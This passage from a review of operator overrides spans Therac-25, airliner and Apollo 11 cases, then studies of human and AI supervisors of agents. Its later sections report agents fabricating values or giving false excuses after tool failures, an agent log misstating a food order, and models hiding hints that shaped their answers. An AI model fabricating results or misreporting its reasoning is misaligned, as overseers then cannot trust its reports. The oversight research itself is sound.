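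The display at Tyler was more dangerous than the frozen camera in the warehouse because the overdose itself caused the reassuring reading. A second ion chamber of the same kind would probably have saturated too. The intercom was useful because it did not depend on measuring the beam.

The 1987 Yakima accident involved a different software fault. The program counted its passes through a setup routine in a variable that could hold nothing above 255, so the count returned to zero on every 256th pass. The zero caused another routine to skip its turntable check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for a guide light.

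### The same error on an older machine

The error behind the Tyler accidents was also present in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, where it caused no known injuries. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students used the Therac-20, and then the problem stopped for months. After hearing about Tyler, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, found that the students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that some of those sequences triggered the error.

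The Therac-20 had electrical circuits, independent of the software, that monitored how the magnets spread the beam and could keep the beam from turning on. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 apparently left out software errors.

Comparing Chicago with Tyler isolates the effect of one design feature better than any other evidence from these accidents. The staff in Chicago knew no more about the cause than the staff in Tyler, and for years they restarted their machine after each blown fuse. The machines differed in other ways too, but the separate circuits in Chicago's machine are enough to explain why these restarts hurt no one, because they stopped the beam before it reached a patient.

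### What the corrections did to the "P" key

AECL's first remedy after Tyler was to disable a different key. In a letter of 15 April 1986, it told clinics to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape over the contacts so that nobody could use it to edit a prescription. The FDA rejected the letter as inadequate notice to customers because it described neither the defect nor the danger. An operator who followed it would still have had no reason to distrust a low reading.

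The first full plan, in June 1986, would have made all 64 numbered malfunctions suspend treatment. AECL then proposed that some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults should still only pause treatment. The FDA refused, reasoning that these faults came from the system that measured the dose and so counted as safety interlocks. Under the final plan of July 1987, any interruption related to dose measurement suspended treatment, and operators had to re-enter every setting before restarting instead of pressing "P" to continue.

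Re-entering the settings slows an operator down but reveals nothing new about the patient or the beam. Other changes gave operators more information. Meaningful messages replaced the cryptic ones, and a sensor on the turntable showed operators its position. A hardware circuit, independent of the software, would shut the beam off after a single excessive pulse. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that nobody could be certain that every software problem had been found, but that he was confident the added safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

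Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue" in the accidents. They blame the reliance on software without hardware backup, poor software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates and the company's failure to follow up reports. They are right not to blame the "P" key alone, since the second Tyler patient died without the operator pressing it. But the key did let operators repeat exposures at Hamilton, Tyler and Yakima, and regulators had asked for it to be restricted before the Tyler and Yakima accidents.

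### AirAsia 8501: switching off the computer behind a warning

AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320 with 162 people on board, was cruising normally from Surabaya in Indonesia to Singapore on 28 December 2014, but a warning kept coming back. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traced the warning to cracked solder in the unit that limits how far the rudder can move. The limit protects the aircraft's structure at high speed. If both of the unit's channels fail, the limit stays locked at its last value, so the fault did not require drastic action.

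Two flight augmentation computers control the limiter. They also steady the aircraft against side-to-side swings, coordinate its turns, calculate the speed limits on the pilots' displays and detect dangerous changes in the wind. The procedure on the cockpit display was to switch the computers off and on again, one at a time, with overhead buttons. The pilots did so after each of the first three warnings, and the limiter returned to normal. The gaps between warnings were 8 minutes 22 seconds, 4 minutes 9 seconds and 1 minute 55 seconds, each about half as long as the one before.

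After the fourth warning, the flight recorder data changed and resembled a pattern from 25 December, when someone had cut power to the same computers by pulling their circuit breakers while the aircraft was on the ground. The Jakarta Post (2015) reported that investigators suspected one of the pilots had pulled a breaker in flight. The breaker for the first computer is overhead, within the pilots' reach, but the one for the second is on a panel behind the first officer's seat. The Christian Science Monitor's *AirAsia crash investigation* described the reset as an unusual decision that would have required the captain to leave his seat.

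The captain had also been in command on 25 December, when he saw an engineer clear the warning with the breakers. He asked whether he could do the same if the warning returned, and the engineer replied that he could reset whenever the instruction appeared on the cockpit display. That instruction was for the overhead buttons, but the captain had just watched the breakers work and might have thought the engineer's permission covered them too.

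The reset had much wider effects in the air. The first computer lost power at about 23:16:27 and regained it 12 seconds later. At 23:16:44 the display showed that both computers had failed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", which lacks several of the limits that keep an A320 from banking or pitching too far. The rudder moved two degrees to the left, and the aircraft rolled left to a bank of 54 degrees.

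Both computers had power again by 23:16:54, but the autopilot stayed off and the controls stayed in alternate law. When KNKT recreated the breaker reset in a simulator, the display showed an instruction to also switch the computers off and on with the overhead buttons to restore their functions. This may be why neither computer was working when the second lost power, even though the first had been powered again for five seconds.

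Nine seconds passed before either pilot moved a control stick. The first officer then pulled his stick back, mostly as far as it would go, and the aircraft climbed steeply to about 38,000 feet. It slowed into an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and fell into the sea, killing everyone on board. KNKT listed the crew's handling of the aircraft after the reset as a contributing factor. The airline had not trained its A320 pilots to recover from such upsets, and better-prepared pilots might have recovered from the difficult situation the reset created.

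Pressing "Continue" acts on the task, whereas pulling a breaker acts on the computer that produces the fault message and on everything else that computer does. The two can look alike because both make the message go away. An operator can judge "Continue" by asking whether the next movement is safe, but judging a breaker pull requires knowing every function that shares the power supply and whether each will come back by itself.

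The A320 also had a way to silence a caution without changing the system that triggered it. Its "emergency cancel" button removes a caution's sound, light and message for the rest of the flight, and leaves a note on the status page. The manual reserves the button for false cautions, and this caution came from a real defect. In KNKT's simulator exercises, the button effectively kept a repeated fault from distracting the pilots. If the pilots had used it, the limiter would still have been faulty, but the computers would have kept running. Leaving the fault alone was probably the best choice available, because it threatened little in the next few hours.

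### Lufthansa 2904: brakes that waited for the wheels

Two people died at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 after an aircraft's logic prevented its brakes from engaging. Lufthansa flight 2904, also an A320, was landing as a weather front crossed the airport. According to the University of Bielefeld's *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the crew had been warned of sudden wind changes and approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. A tailwind increased the aircraft's ground speed further.

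The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left wheels came down nine seconds and 755 metres later. During those nine seconds the pilot tried to brake, found that nothing happened and asked the captain beside him for help. The official report, as transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives separate conditions for each means of slowing down:

| Device | Condition for working |
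|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheels on both turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Wheels on both main landing gears turning at 80% or more of a calculated reference speed |
| Wheel brakes, alternate mode | Crew switches off the anti-skid and nose-wheel steering system |

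The first two rules exist because full spoilers or reverse thrust could bring down an aircraft that is still flying. The designers used compressed shock absorbers and spinning wheels as signs that the aircraft had landed. At Warsaw, the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left shock absorber was not compressed. In an analysis published by the University of Bielefeld, Clive Leyman, a former head of A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, also pointed to the flooded runway. The tyres slid on the water, so the wheels did not spin up as the logic required.

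Once the left wheels were down, the spoilers and reversers began to work, but the wheel brakes started working about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. One pilot and one of the 64 passengers died, and the other passengers escaped from the fire.

The crew did have an override for the wheel brakes, the anti-skid switch in the last row of the table, but the report describes none for the spoilers or reversers. To use the switch, the crew would have had to recognise within seconds that the logic was preventing braking, not a broken brake. Even then it might have helped little, because brakes without anti-skid protection easily lock the wheels on a wet surface. The investigators concluded that locked wheels had slid anyway on a cushion of water and steam near the end of the runway.

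An override for the spoilers would probably have helped more, by pressing the aircraft onto the runway sooner, but it would also have let a pilot deploy them by mistake in the air. The report covers a single landing in which the lock did harm, and does not show how often the same lock prevented a crash. A better test for landing, such as accepting a single compressed shock absorber in some circumstances, could reduce this kind of false stop without giving pilots an unrestricted override.

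### Apollo 11: alarms that controllers had already studied

The final case ended well. On 20 July 1969, as Apollo 11's lunar module descended towards the Moon, its guidance computer displayed program alarm 1202, and a few minutes later 1201. The two astronauts did not recognise the codes and asked for an explanation. Flight controllers in Houston told them to carry on.

The controllers could answer quickly because they had made a mistake in a simulation earlier that month, calling off a landing unnecessarily after a program alarm. Jack Garman, an engineer who supported the guidance controllers, then listed the alarms and what to do about each. Both 1202 and 1201 indicated that the computer had too many jobs to fit into its memory. It responded by restarting and resuming the most important jobs, such as steering, while dropping others. The landing could go on if the alarms did not become continuous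 and guidance still worked. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, could check whether guidance was working against the data arriving from the spacecraft.

Nobody in Houston knew at that point why the computer was overloaded. Engineers later traced the problem to a radar that was taking up the computer's time with needless signals. The controllers did know which functions the overload would affect and what would make it dangerous, and that was enough for the decision. The crew could also abandon the descent and return to orbit, using a separate backup guidance computer if necessary.

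### Cause, state and barrier

In each case, the operators' position depended on whether they knew what had caused the fault, whether they could see the machine's state, and whether an independent barrier remained if they were wrong.

| Case | Was the cause known? | Was the state visible? | Did an independent barrier remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 at Tyler, March 1986 | No. The code had no useful explanation | No. The dose reading was wrong, and staff could neither see nor hear the patient | No |
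| AirAsia 8501 | In part. The crew knew which function had failed, but not that solder had cracked | Before the reset, largely yes. The later effects of the reset were hard to foresee | No. The reset removed several automatic protections |
| Lufthansa 2904 | Probably not in the seconds available | In part. The crew could feel that the brakes were not working | No. An embankment stood beyond the runway |
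| Apollo 11 | In part. Controllers knew what the codes meant, but not why the computer was overloaded | Yes, through data sent to the ground | Yes. The crew could abandon the landing |

The controllers in Houston made a good decision on Apollo 11 without a full diagnosis. The AirAsia pilots knew roughly as much about the cause of their own fault, but that was not enough to protect them. The important difference was what each group knew about the response. Garman's list covered the consequences of continuing, while the AirAsia crew had a procedure for the buttons but only an experience on the ground to guide them on the breakers.

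Of the three factors, only the lack of a barrier was common to all three accidents. The Therac-20 is a reason to give it the most weight, because its users lacked both a diagnosis and a clear view of the machine's state, but the machine had a barrier and no harm resulted. Apollo 11 was strong on all three factors, so it cannot show which of them made continuing safe. The four cases were also chosen for their interest and are too few for a statistical comparison.

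The cases also differ in how safely the operators could wait. The Therac-25 operators could have waited with little harm to the patient, and the AirAsia crew could have flown on with the warning. At Warsaw, Lufthansa 2904 used up about 80 metres of runway with every second of waiting. It is the only one of the four cases in which waiting was itself the main danger, and there the delay came from the aircraft.

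### The overrides that nobody investigates

Investigators choose their cases by outcome, which limits what their reports can show about overrides. Suppose operators override 100,000 stops and 20 of those overrides injure someone. If investigators examine only those 20 cases, every override in their files ends in injury, although the true rate is 1 in 5,000. The files would look the same if operators had overridden only 40 stops and injured someone in half of those cases. So accident reports cannot supply the probability that a stop is true, which the decision model needs.

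The benefits of holding are just as hard to find. An operator who stops, calls a technician and prevents an overdose has no accident to report, and no one opens an inquiry into an afternoon lost to false alarms. The Apollo 11 example is biased the other way, because people retell bold decisions that succeeded.

Many harmful events never reach investigators. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such events. The FDA apparently did not learn of the first Therac-25 overdose, in Georgia in June 1985, until after the Tyler accidents. When staff at Yakima asked AECL that winter about a patient's puzzling striped burn, the company replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently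 been no similar cases.

Flight recorders can fill part of the gap because they also keep data from flights without accidents. The AirAsia aircraft's recorder held 73 flights from before the accident, and the rudder limiter had failed on 13 of them. Two flights on 19 December had 22 failures in total, and the crews cleared every one with the standard button reset and landed safely. On a few later flights, one of the limiter's two channels was out for the whole flight, also without an accident. These records suggest that both using the approved reset and leaving a partial fault alone were usually safe in the short run. They contain no other in-flight reset by circuit breaker, so they cannot show how dangerous that method was.

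Successful resets can also hide a fault that is getting worse. The airline's defect system logged the 22 failures of 19 December as a single event, and engineers closed the entry after a test found no problem. Each reset had worked, so each test started on a system that seemed healthy. KNKT listed weak analysis of maintenance data as a contributing factor, because it left the fault unresolved while the failures came more and more often.

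Even in a thorough report, investigators choose what counts as a cause. Researchers at the University of Bielefeld reanalysed the Warsaw accident and found important factors that the official report mentioned but left out of its list of causes. A count of how often overrides or locked controls contribute to accidents would miss such factors if it relied only on the official lists.

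## Experiments on how people and AI supervisors decide to intervene

Accident files don't include the overrides that went well. Experimenters can count those too, because they decide which warnings are true and record each response.

### Answering a share of the alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-control task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and came in three levels of urgency, marked by colour and sound. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

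Psychologists call the majority's behaviour *probability matching*. Ellerby and Tunney write in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task* that people tend to spread their choices this way even when it lowers their total reward. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers 75% of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time, because 75% of the alarms they ignore are true.

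Matching can be even worse when one mistake causes a far larger loss than the other. In the warehouse example, 4.7% of stops are true. A worker who matched would hold at a random 4.7% of stops and force the robot through the rest. With *L* at 50*W*, the average loss would be 2.3*W* per stop, barely less than the 2.4*W* from forcing every stop and more than twice the *W* from holding every time.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies signal detection theory to AI overseers. The theory distinguishes *sensitivity*, which is how well someone can tell a real problem from a false one, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence of a problem they want before acting. A response rate mixes the two. Habituation can raise the criterion without changing sensitivity.

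Every alarm the students answered took attention from their main task, so they were not necessarily careless to ignore some. A worker with other robots to look after has a similar reason to ignore some alarms.

### Losing track of the machine

Automation can leave people badly prepared to intervene because it takes over the work that maintained their *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A person who chooses each of a robot's actions has to look at the aisle and the shelves, while one who only watches can turn to other work. When the robot stops, the person watching has to work out what it was doing before deciding how to respond.

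Researchers have pooled 18 experiments that compared lighter with heavier automation of the same task. While the automation worked, performance tended to be better with heavier automation, with an average rank correlation of +0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, performance tended to be worse with heavier automation (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29), though of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found a decline, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

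The risk seemed greatest when automation chose the action as well as analysing the situation. In six experiments that crossed from analysis to choosing the action, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, only two of the six seem to have measured that performance, so the figure is less reliable than it looks.

In their discussion of the pooled analysis, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. They also had to take over when breakdowns occurred, which tests manual skill as well as awareness. Pressing "Continue" takes no skill, so a worker who has lost track of the robot can press it without first finding out what state the robot is in.

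### Interventions that made things worse

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over from a robot and whether doing so helps. Eight people familiar with remote robot control watched a simulated robot arm learn three handling tasks. They could take over when they judged it was failing or making too little progress. For comparison, the researchers trained a highly successful program for each task and used it to estimate how far the robot was from its goal at any moment.

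The quality of the robot's current move was about the same when people stepped in as at other times. People tended to take over after the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal, which may be partly because the study's protocol treated slow progress as a reason to step in. Even so, slow progress was a weak predictor of takeovers. People intervened at only 17.5% of the moments that a progress-based rule flagged, compared with 8.4% of moments picked at random.

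In 30.1% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took control. Individual corrections were better than the robot's own moves in between 51.8% and 69.9% of cases. These figures depend on the trained program's estimates, which may give a low score to a person who grasps an object from the other side, even if that method would have worked. Even so, people who correctly saw that the robot was stuck often did not know how to free it.

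Supervisors can also do harm by blocking work that was going well. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both this error and the opposite one, allowing actions that should have been blocked. The study analysed 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

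One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They allowed 40.4% of the actions that went too far (blocking the other 59.6%) and blocked 5.9% of the necessary ones. These two error rates add up to about 46%, well below the 100% expected from someone who cannot tell the two kinds of action apart.

The 40.4% approval rate for excessive actions probably overstates how much harm participants let through, because the assigned task defined which actions counted as excessive. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that item, the group approved 32% of the excessive actions.

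In a second group, an AI model let eight necessary actions through and passed the other ten to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions and 3.1% of the necessary ones. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. Most chose "ask" and approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked them about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions.

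The second and third groups answered 10 and about 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the first group, yet neither blocked more of the excessive actions. If people approved these actions mainly because they were tired of prompts, fewer prompts should have helped. But the study took about 11 minutes, which is little time for habituation to develop. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) considers heavier loads, contrasting a system that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. However, it models reviewer fatigue mathematically and did not observe human reviewers.

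### What a log cannot show

Judging whether an intervention helped requires knowing how the work would have gone without it, but ordinary records contain only what happened. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), people who had worked with AI agents recalled the most serious difficulty in each task. Of 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, 76.0% moved forward through human intervention, and in 23.0% the agent recovered on its own. Some agents in the first group might also have recovered if left alone, so people cannot be credited with rescuing all of the 76.0%.

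The choice of when to intervene also biases the evidence. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of one physicist supervising an agent that wrote scientific software, found no instance in which the physicist's intuition was wrong or misleading. The paper attributes this to selection, since the physicist stepped in only when the agent was stuck. Interrupting the agent when it was doing well would have better tested whether the physicist could do harm.

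Studies cited in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people and agents together did better than agents alone. Teams can do better on average even when many interventions are harmful, as long as more of them are helpful.

Another approach is to ask experts afterwards when someone should have stepped in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people barely agreed on the timing, even though they applied the same written criteria to the same agent's run.

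### Replaying the run both ways

A computer can sometimes return to the moment before an intervention and try the alternative. Canale and Soulis (2026) used this to test AI supervisors in *ReplayRCA*. The test included no human supervisors. The AI supervisors watched agents that were still running and chose whether to let them proceed or to intervene, so they never had to decide whether to restart a stalled agent.

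The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop. They had to pay compensation for late deliveries, apply product recalls or record damaged stock, using tools to search documents and change records. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy stored alongside the current one, or a memo with a dull title that changed the promised delivery dates. At the end, a program compared the shop's records with the correct result, down to the cent.

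Before each irreversible action (issuing a refund, cancelling an order, sending an email, adjusting the stock or declaring the task finished), the supervisor saw the agent's run so far. It could let the action go ahead or replace it with one action of its own, such as opening a document or refunding a different amount. It could replace only one action per run, could not send the agent advice, and did not know how the run would end.

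To measure an intervention's effect, the test software restored the shop to its exact state before the pending action, carried out the supervisor's replacement action, and let the same agent continue to the end. It did this five times because the agent's behavior varied between runs. It then repeated the process with the agent's original action. The effect is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original. If four of five runs succeed with the replacement and one of five with the original, the effect is +60 percentage points.

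Repeating the original action is an important comparison because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without help, and the supervisor would otherwise get credit for the recovery. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Each of the five supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 had been heading for failure and 25 for success.

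| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Effect on success rate | Intervened in succeeding runs | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0.0 points |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
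| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0.0 points |

The effects are average changes in the success rate, not counts of rescued runs. If each of the 62 failing runs were continued once, a 45.5-point increase would mean about 28 more successes, and a 30.6-point increase about 19. The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but saved fewer than half, so they were better at noticing problems than fixing them, as were the people steering the robot arm.

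The three weaker agents produced all the failing runs, while a stronger one produced 18 of the 25 successes. A supervisor could therefore have done well just by recognising the agent's style. Canale and Soulis checked for this using extra successful runs by the weaker agents. Supervisors intervened in 8% of the weaker agents' successes and 18% of the stronger agent's, whereas supervisors relying on style would have intervened more often in the weaker agents' runs.

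### Why so few working runs broke

The supervisors intervened 17 times in total in runs that were succeeding, and on average did no damage. The +0.8 points in the table is one extra success in 125 continuations. In most of these cases, the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own, and the agent still completed the task.

The way runs were selected made this result more likely. The test included a successful run only if at least four of five replays from its first irreversible action also succeeded. This excluded the less reliable successes, which a mistaken intervention could more easily have turned into failures. An average near zero could also hide harm to one run if another improved.

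A separate part of the study shows that replacing an agent's action can do harm. In one run, the agent had failed only because it did not send a customer a complete email. Gemini 3.8 Flash, reviewing the whole run, proposed changing a refund of €2.66 to €12.26. None of the five continuations with the new amount succeeded, compared with three of five when the agent repeated its original refund.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

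In that part of the study, 13 models each reviewed the 62 failed runs afterward. They were told that the run had failed and could replace one action at any step. The highest-scoring model, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Four models served both as live supervisors and as analysts after the event. For three of them, scores in the two roles did not differ reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better analysts, at +45.2 points, but the weakest live supervisor, at +30.6.

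GPT-6.1 Sol's live interventions tended to come early. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it chose when looking back. It made the agent read something instead of correcting the pending action in 81% of its live interventions, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent can still pay the wrong refund after reading the right policy. Only one of the four models showed a clear gap between its live interventions and its choices in hindsight, but that is a reason not to choose a supervisor solely by how well it explains past failures.

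The results come from one simulated shop, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failures. The same model was also one of the supervisors, so it often judged its own work. The method could be more widely useful than the ranking. Researchers could restore a stalled agent to the moment it halted, then force it on in some replays and hold it in others to learn which stops were warranted. This requires an environment that a computer can restore exactly, so it would not work for decisions about treating hospital patients.

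### Rare faults, pressure and blame

Problems are far more common in these experiments than in most workplaces. Between a quarter and three quarters of the students' alarms were true, 7 of the simulated assistant's 18 actions went too far, and 62 of the 87 replayed runs were heading for failure. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that, in practice, most warnings can be false even when the detector is very sensitive.

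The difference could reverse conclusions about which supervisor is best. Canale and Soulis deducted five points from their overall score for each intervention, so 20 interruptions lowered the score as much as one failed run. Suppose that only 1 run in 100 is heading for failure, that each supervisor intervenes at the same rates as in the test, and that interrupting a good run does no harm beyond the deduction. Over 10,000 runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash would save about 45 but interrupt 887, of which 792 were going well. The interruptions would lower the score about as much as 44 failed runs, cancelling nearly all the benefit of the runs it saved.

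Claude Haiku 5.5, which came third in the test, would now come first, with a net gain of about 11 runs. GPT-6 Luna would have a net loss of about 130 runs. These figures are rough because each false-alarm rate comes from only 25 runs.

Rare faults are also hard to study with people. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and each participant watches 60 actions in an hour, about 94% of participants will not see a dangerous one. Experimenters therefore make faults more frequent, which removes the long quiet periods in which habituation develops. Using AI supervisors instead does not solve this problem. Those in *ReplayRCA* saw only the current run, so they could not habituate to earlier false alarms.

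*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the cost of delay and a sense of responsibility among the factors that affect whether an overseer intervenes. Laboratory tasks involve little of either. The students' main task put some pressure on their attention, but nobody was waiting for a delivery. Ting Yan's participants received $10 for supervising a simulation that touched no real accounts, so wrongly approving a deletion destroyed nothing.

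How these omissions bias the results is unclear. A worker who expects to be blamed for an injury may leave the robot stopped every time it halts, while one whose manager counts late deliveries may override the stop. The Therac-25 operators were under both kinds of pressure, since they had other patients to treat and one already lying under the beam.

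## Experiments on what the operator can see of the machine's state

In the decision model, a camera picture helped the worker only because it tended to look different in true and false stops. A designer could also show the worker an error code, a record of the robot's actions, the robot's own explanation or readings from inside its software. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) tests whether people can predict a model's output, how far they follow it, and whether they detect its errors, because it argues that nobody can directly measure how understandable a model is. A display may help with one of these and not the others, and an operator facing a stall depends most on detecting errors.

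### An error code

Experiments with AI agents give some idea of how much an error code helps in detecting a fault. An agent relies on tools, such as a database or a payment service, much as the worker relies on the robot, and must decide whether to continue when one fails. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers made tools fail partway through a task. Agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so some of the 58.8% may reflect suspicion that would have arisen even if the tool had worked. Asking the agents to check each result did not improve detection.

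An explicit error therefore helps reveal that something has failed. The worker in the aisle already knows that because the robot has halted, but still needs to know whether it is safe to continue.

A reader may understand an error message and still not know what to do next. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four AI agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and made one tool fail in each run. Every task had a second route to the answer. When the error was "permission denied", the agents reached the right answer in 6.6% of runs, and in 78.1% they reported failure or gave no result. When the error was "not found", they succeeded in 58.6% of runs. The two messages were equally plain, and retrying could not clear either fault. The comparison is rough because not every task could include every fault.

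### A record of the agent's actions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of whether people can find errors in an agent's log. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could consult the agent's plans, actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

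In another task, the log listed three items added to a food order, but the browser cart contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it. A shorter log might have made the guessed aquarium price easier to spot, but it would not have revealed the missing item, because the log was wrong.

The second study tested three kinds of summary on finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements for the answer followed by the agent's assumptions.

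| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The checklist did best but took the longest. Each summary was tested on its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a web page, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the misreading.

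The third study compared the ordinary log with a display that added the checklist to the full log, with highlights and links between the two. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new display and 35 out of 48 with the ordinary log, a difference that could easily be chance.

Counts recovered from the published averages show that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, old and new. The gain came entirely from the right answers. People rejected two of these with the old display and none with the new one. If these had been override decisions, the new display would have prevented some needless holds but let through just as many harmful continuations.

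Confidence changed more than accuracy did. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 on average with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. For people who accepted a right answer, the averages were 5.0 and 4.7. Doubt was therefore a useful warning of a wrong answer with the old display, but with the new one people were about equally sure of the right and wrong answers they accepted. The samples are small, and the true rise in confidence in wrong answers could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

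The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's log, so it showed a green tick beside every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the agent had not met it. A tick beside "aisle clear" that just repeats the robot's own sensor reading would mislead the worker in the same way.

The new display did save time. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271. That could matter when waiting is dangerous. But the participants in this study judged finished work, and none had to decide whether a halted agent should continue.

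### The agent's own explanation

An operator could also ask the agent why it stopped, but the answer is useful only if the agent reports the fault. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested whether an agent would do this. They gave an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, 688 requests for values such as an account balance. Each time, the agent's tool returned data that could not answer the request.

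When the tool marked its reply as an error, the agent never invented a value or gave a false excuse. When the tool marked the reply as successful but put "[REDACTED]" where the value should have been, 45.3% of responses were dishonest, meaning the agent either presented an unsupported value or gave a false reason for having none. Across all types of failure, 14.1% of responses were dishonest.

False excuses were rare, appearing in only one of the 688 responses under the main prompt and in 12 under a more neutral one. A typical false excuse would be that the agent cannot access account balances, although it has a tool for doing so. An operator who believes this may abandon a task that a retry could have completed.

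When the prompt required the agent to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering, the dishonest share fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, asking the agent to check each result had no such effect. One likely reason is that the agent can see that a redacted or garbled value is unusable, but has no visible sign that a plausible value is wrong. Since all 688 replies were unusable, the drop to 0.9% doesn't show how often the agent would write "FAILED" when the data was good.

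An agent can report a fault honestly and still give the wrong reason for its behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation *faithful* only if it correctly describes the computation that produced the output, which includes giving every critical cause.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether models that write out their reasoning before they answer acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Each of 12 models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. Chen and colleagues had developed the six kinds in an earlier test. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and in those Young could check whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it.

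Models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. In a separate keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A short status message to an operator is more like the final answer, so it may omit a cause that the reasoning mentions.

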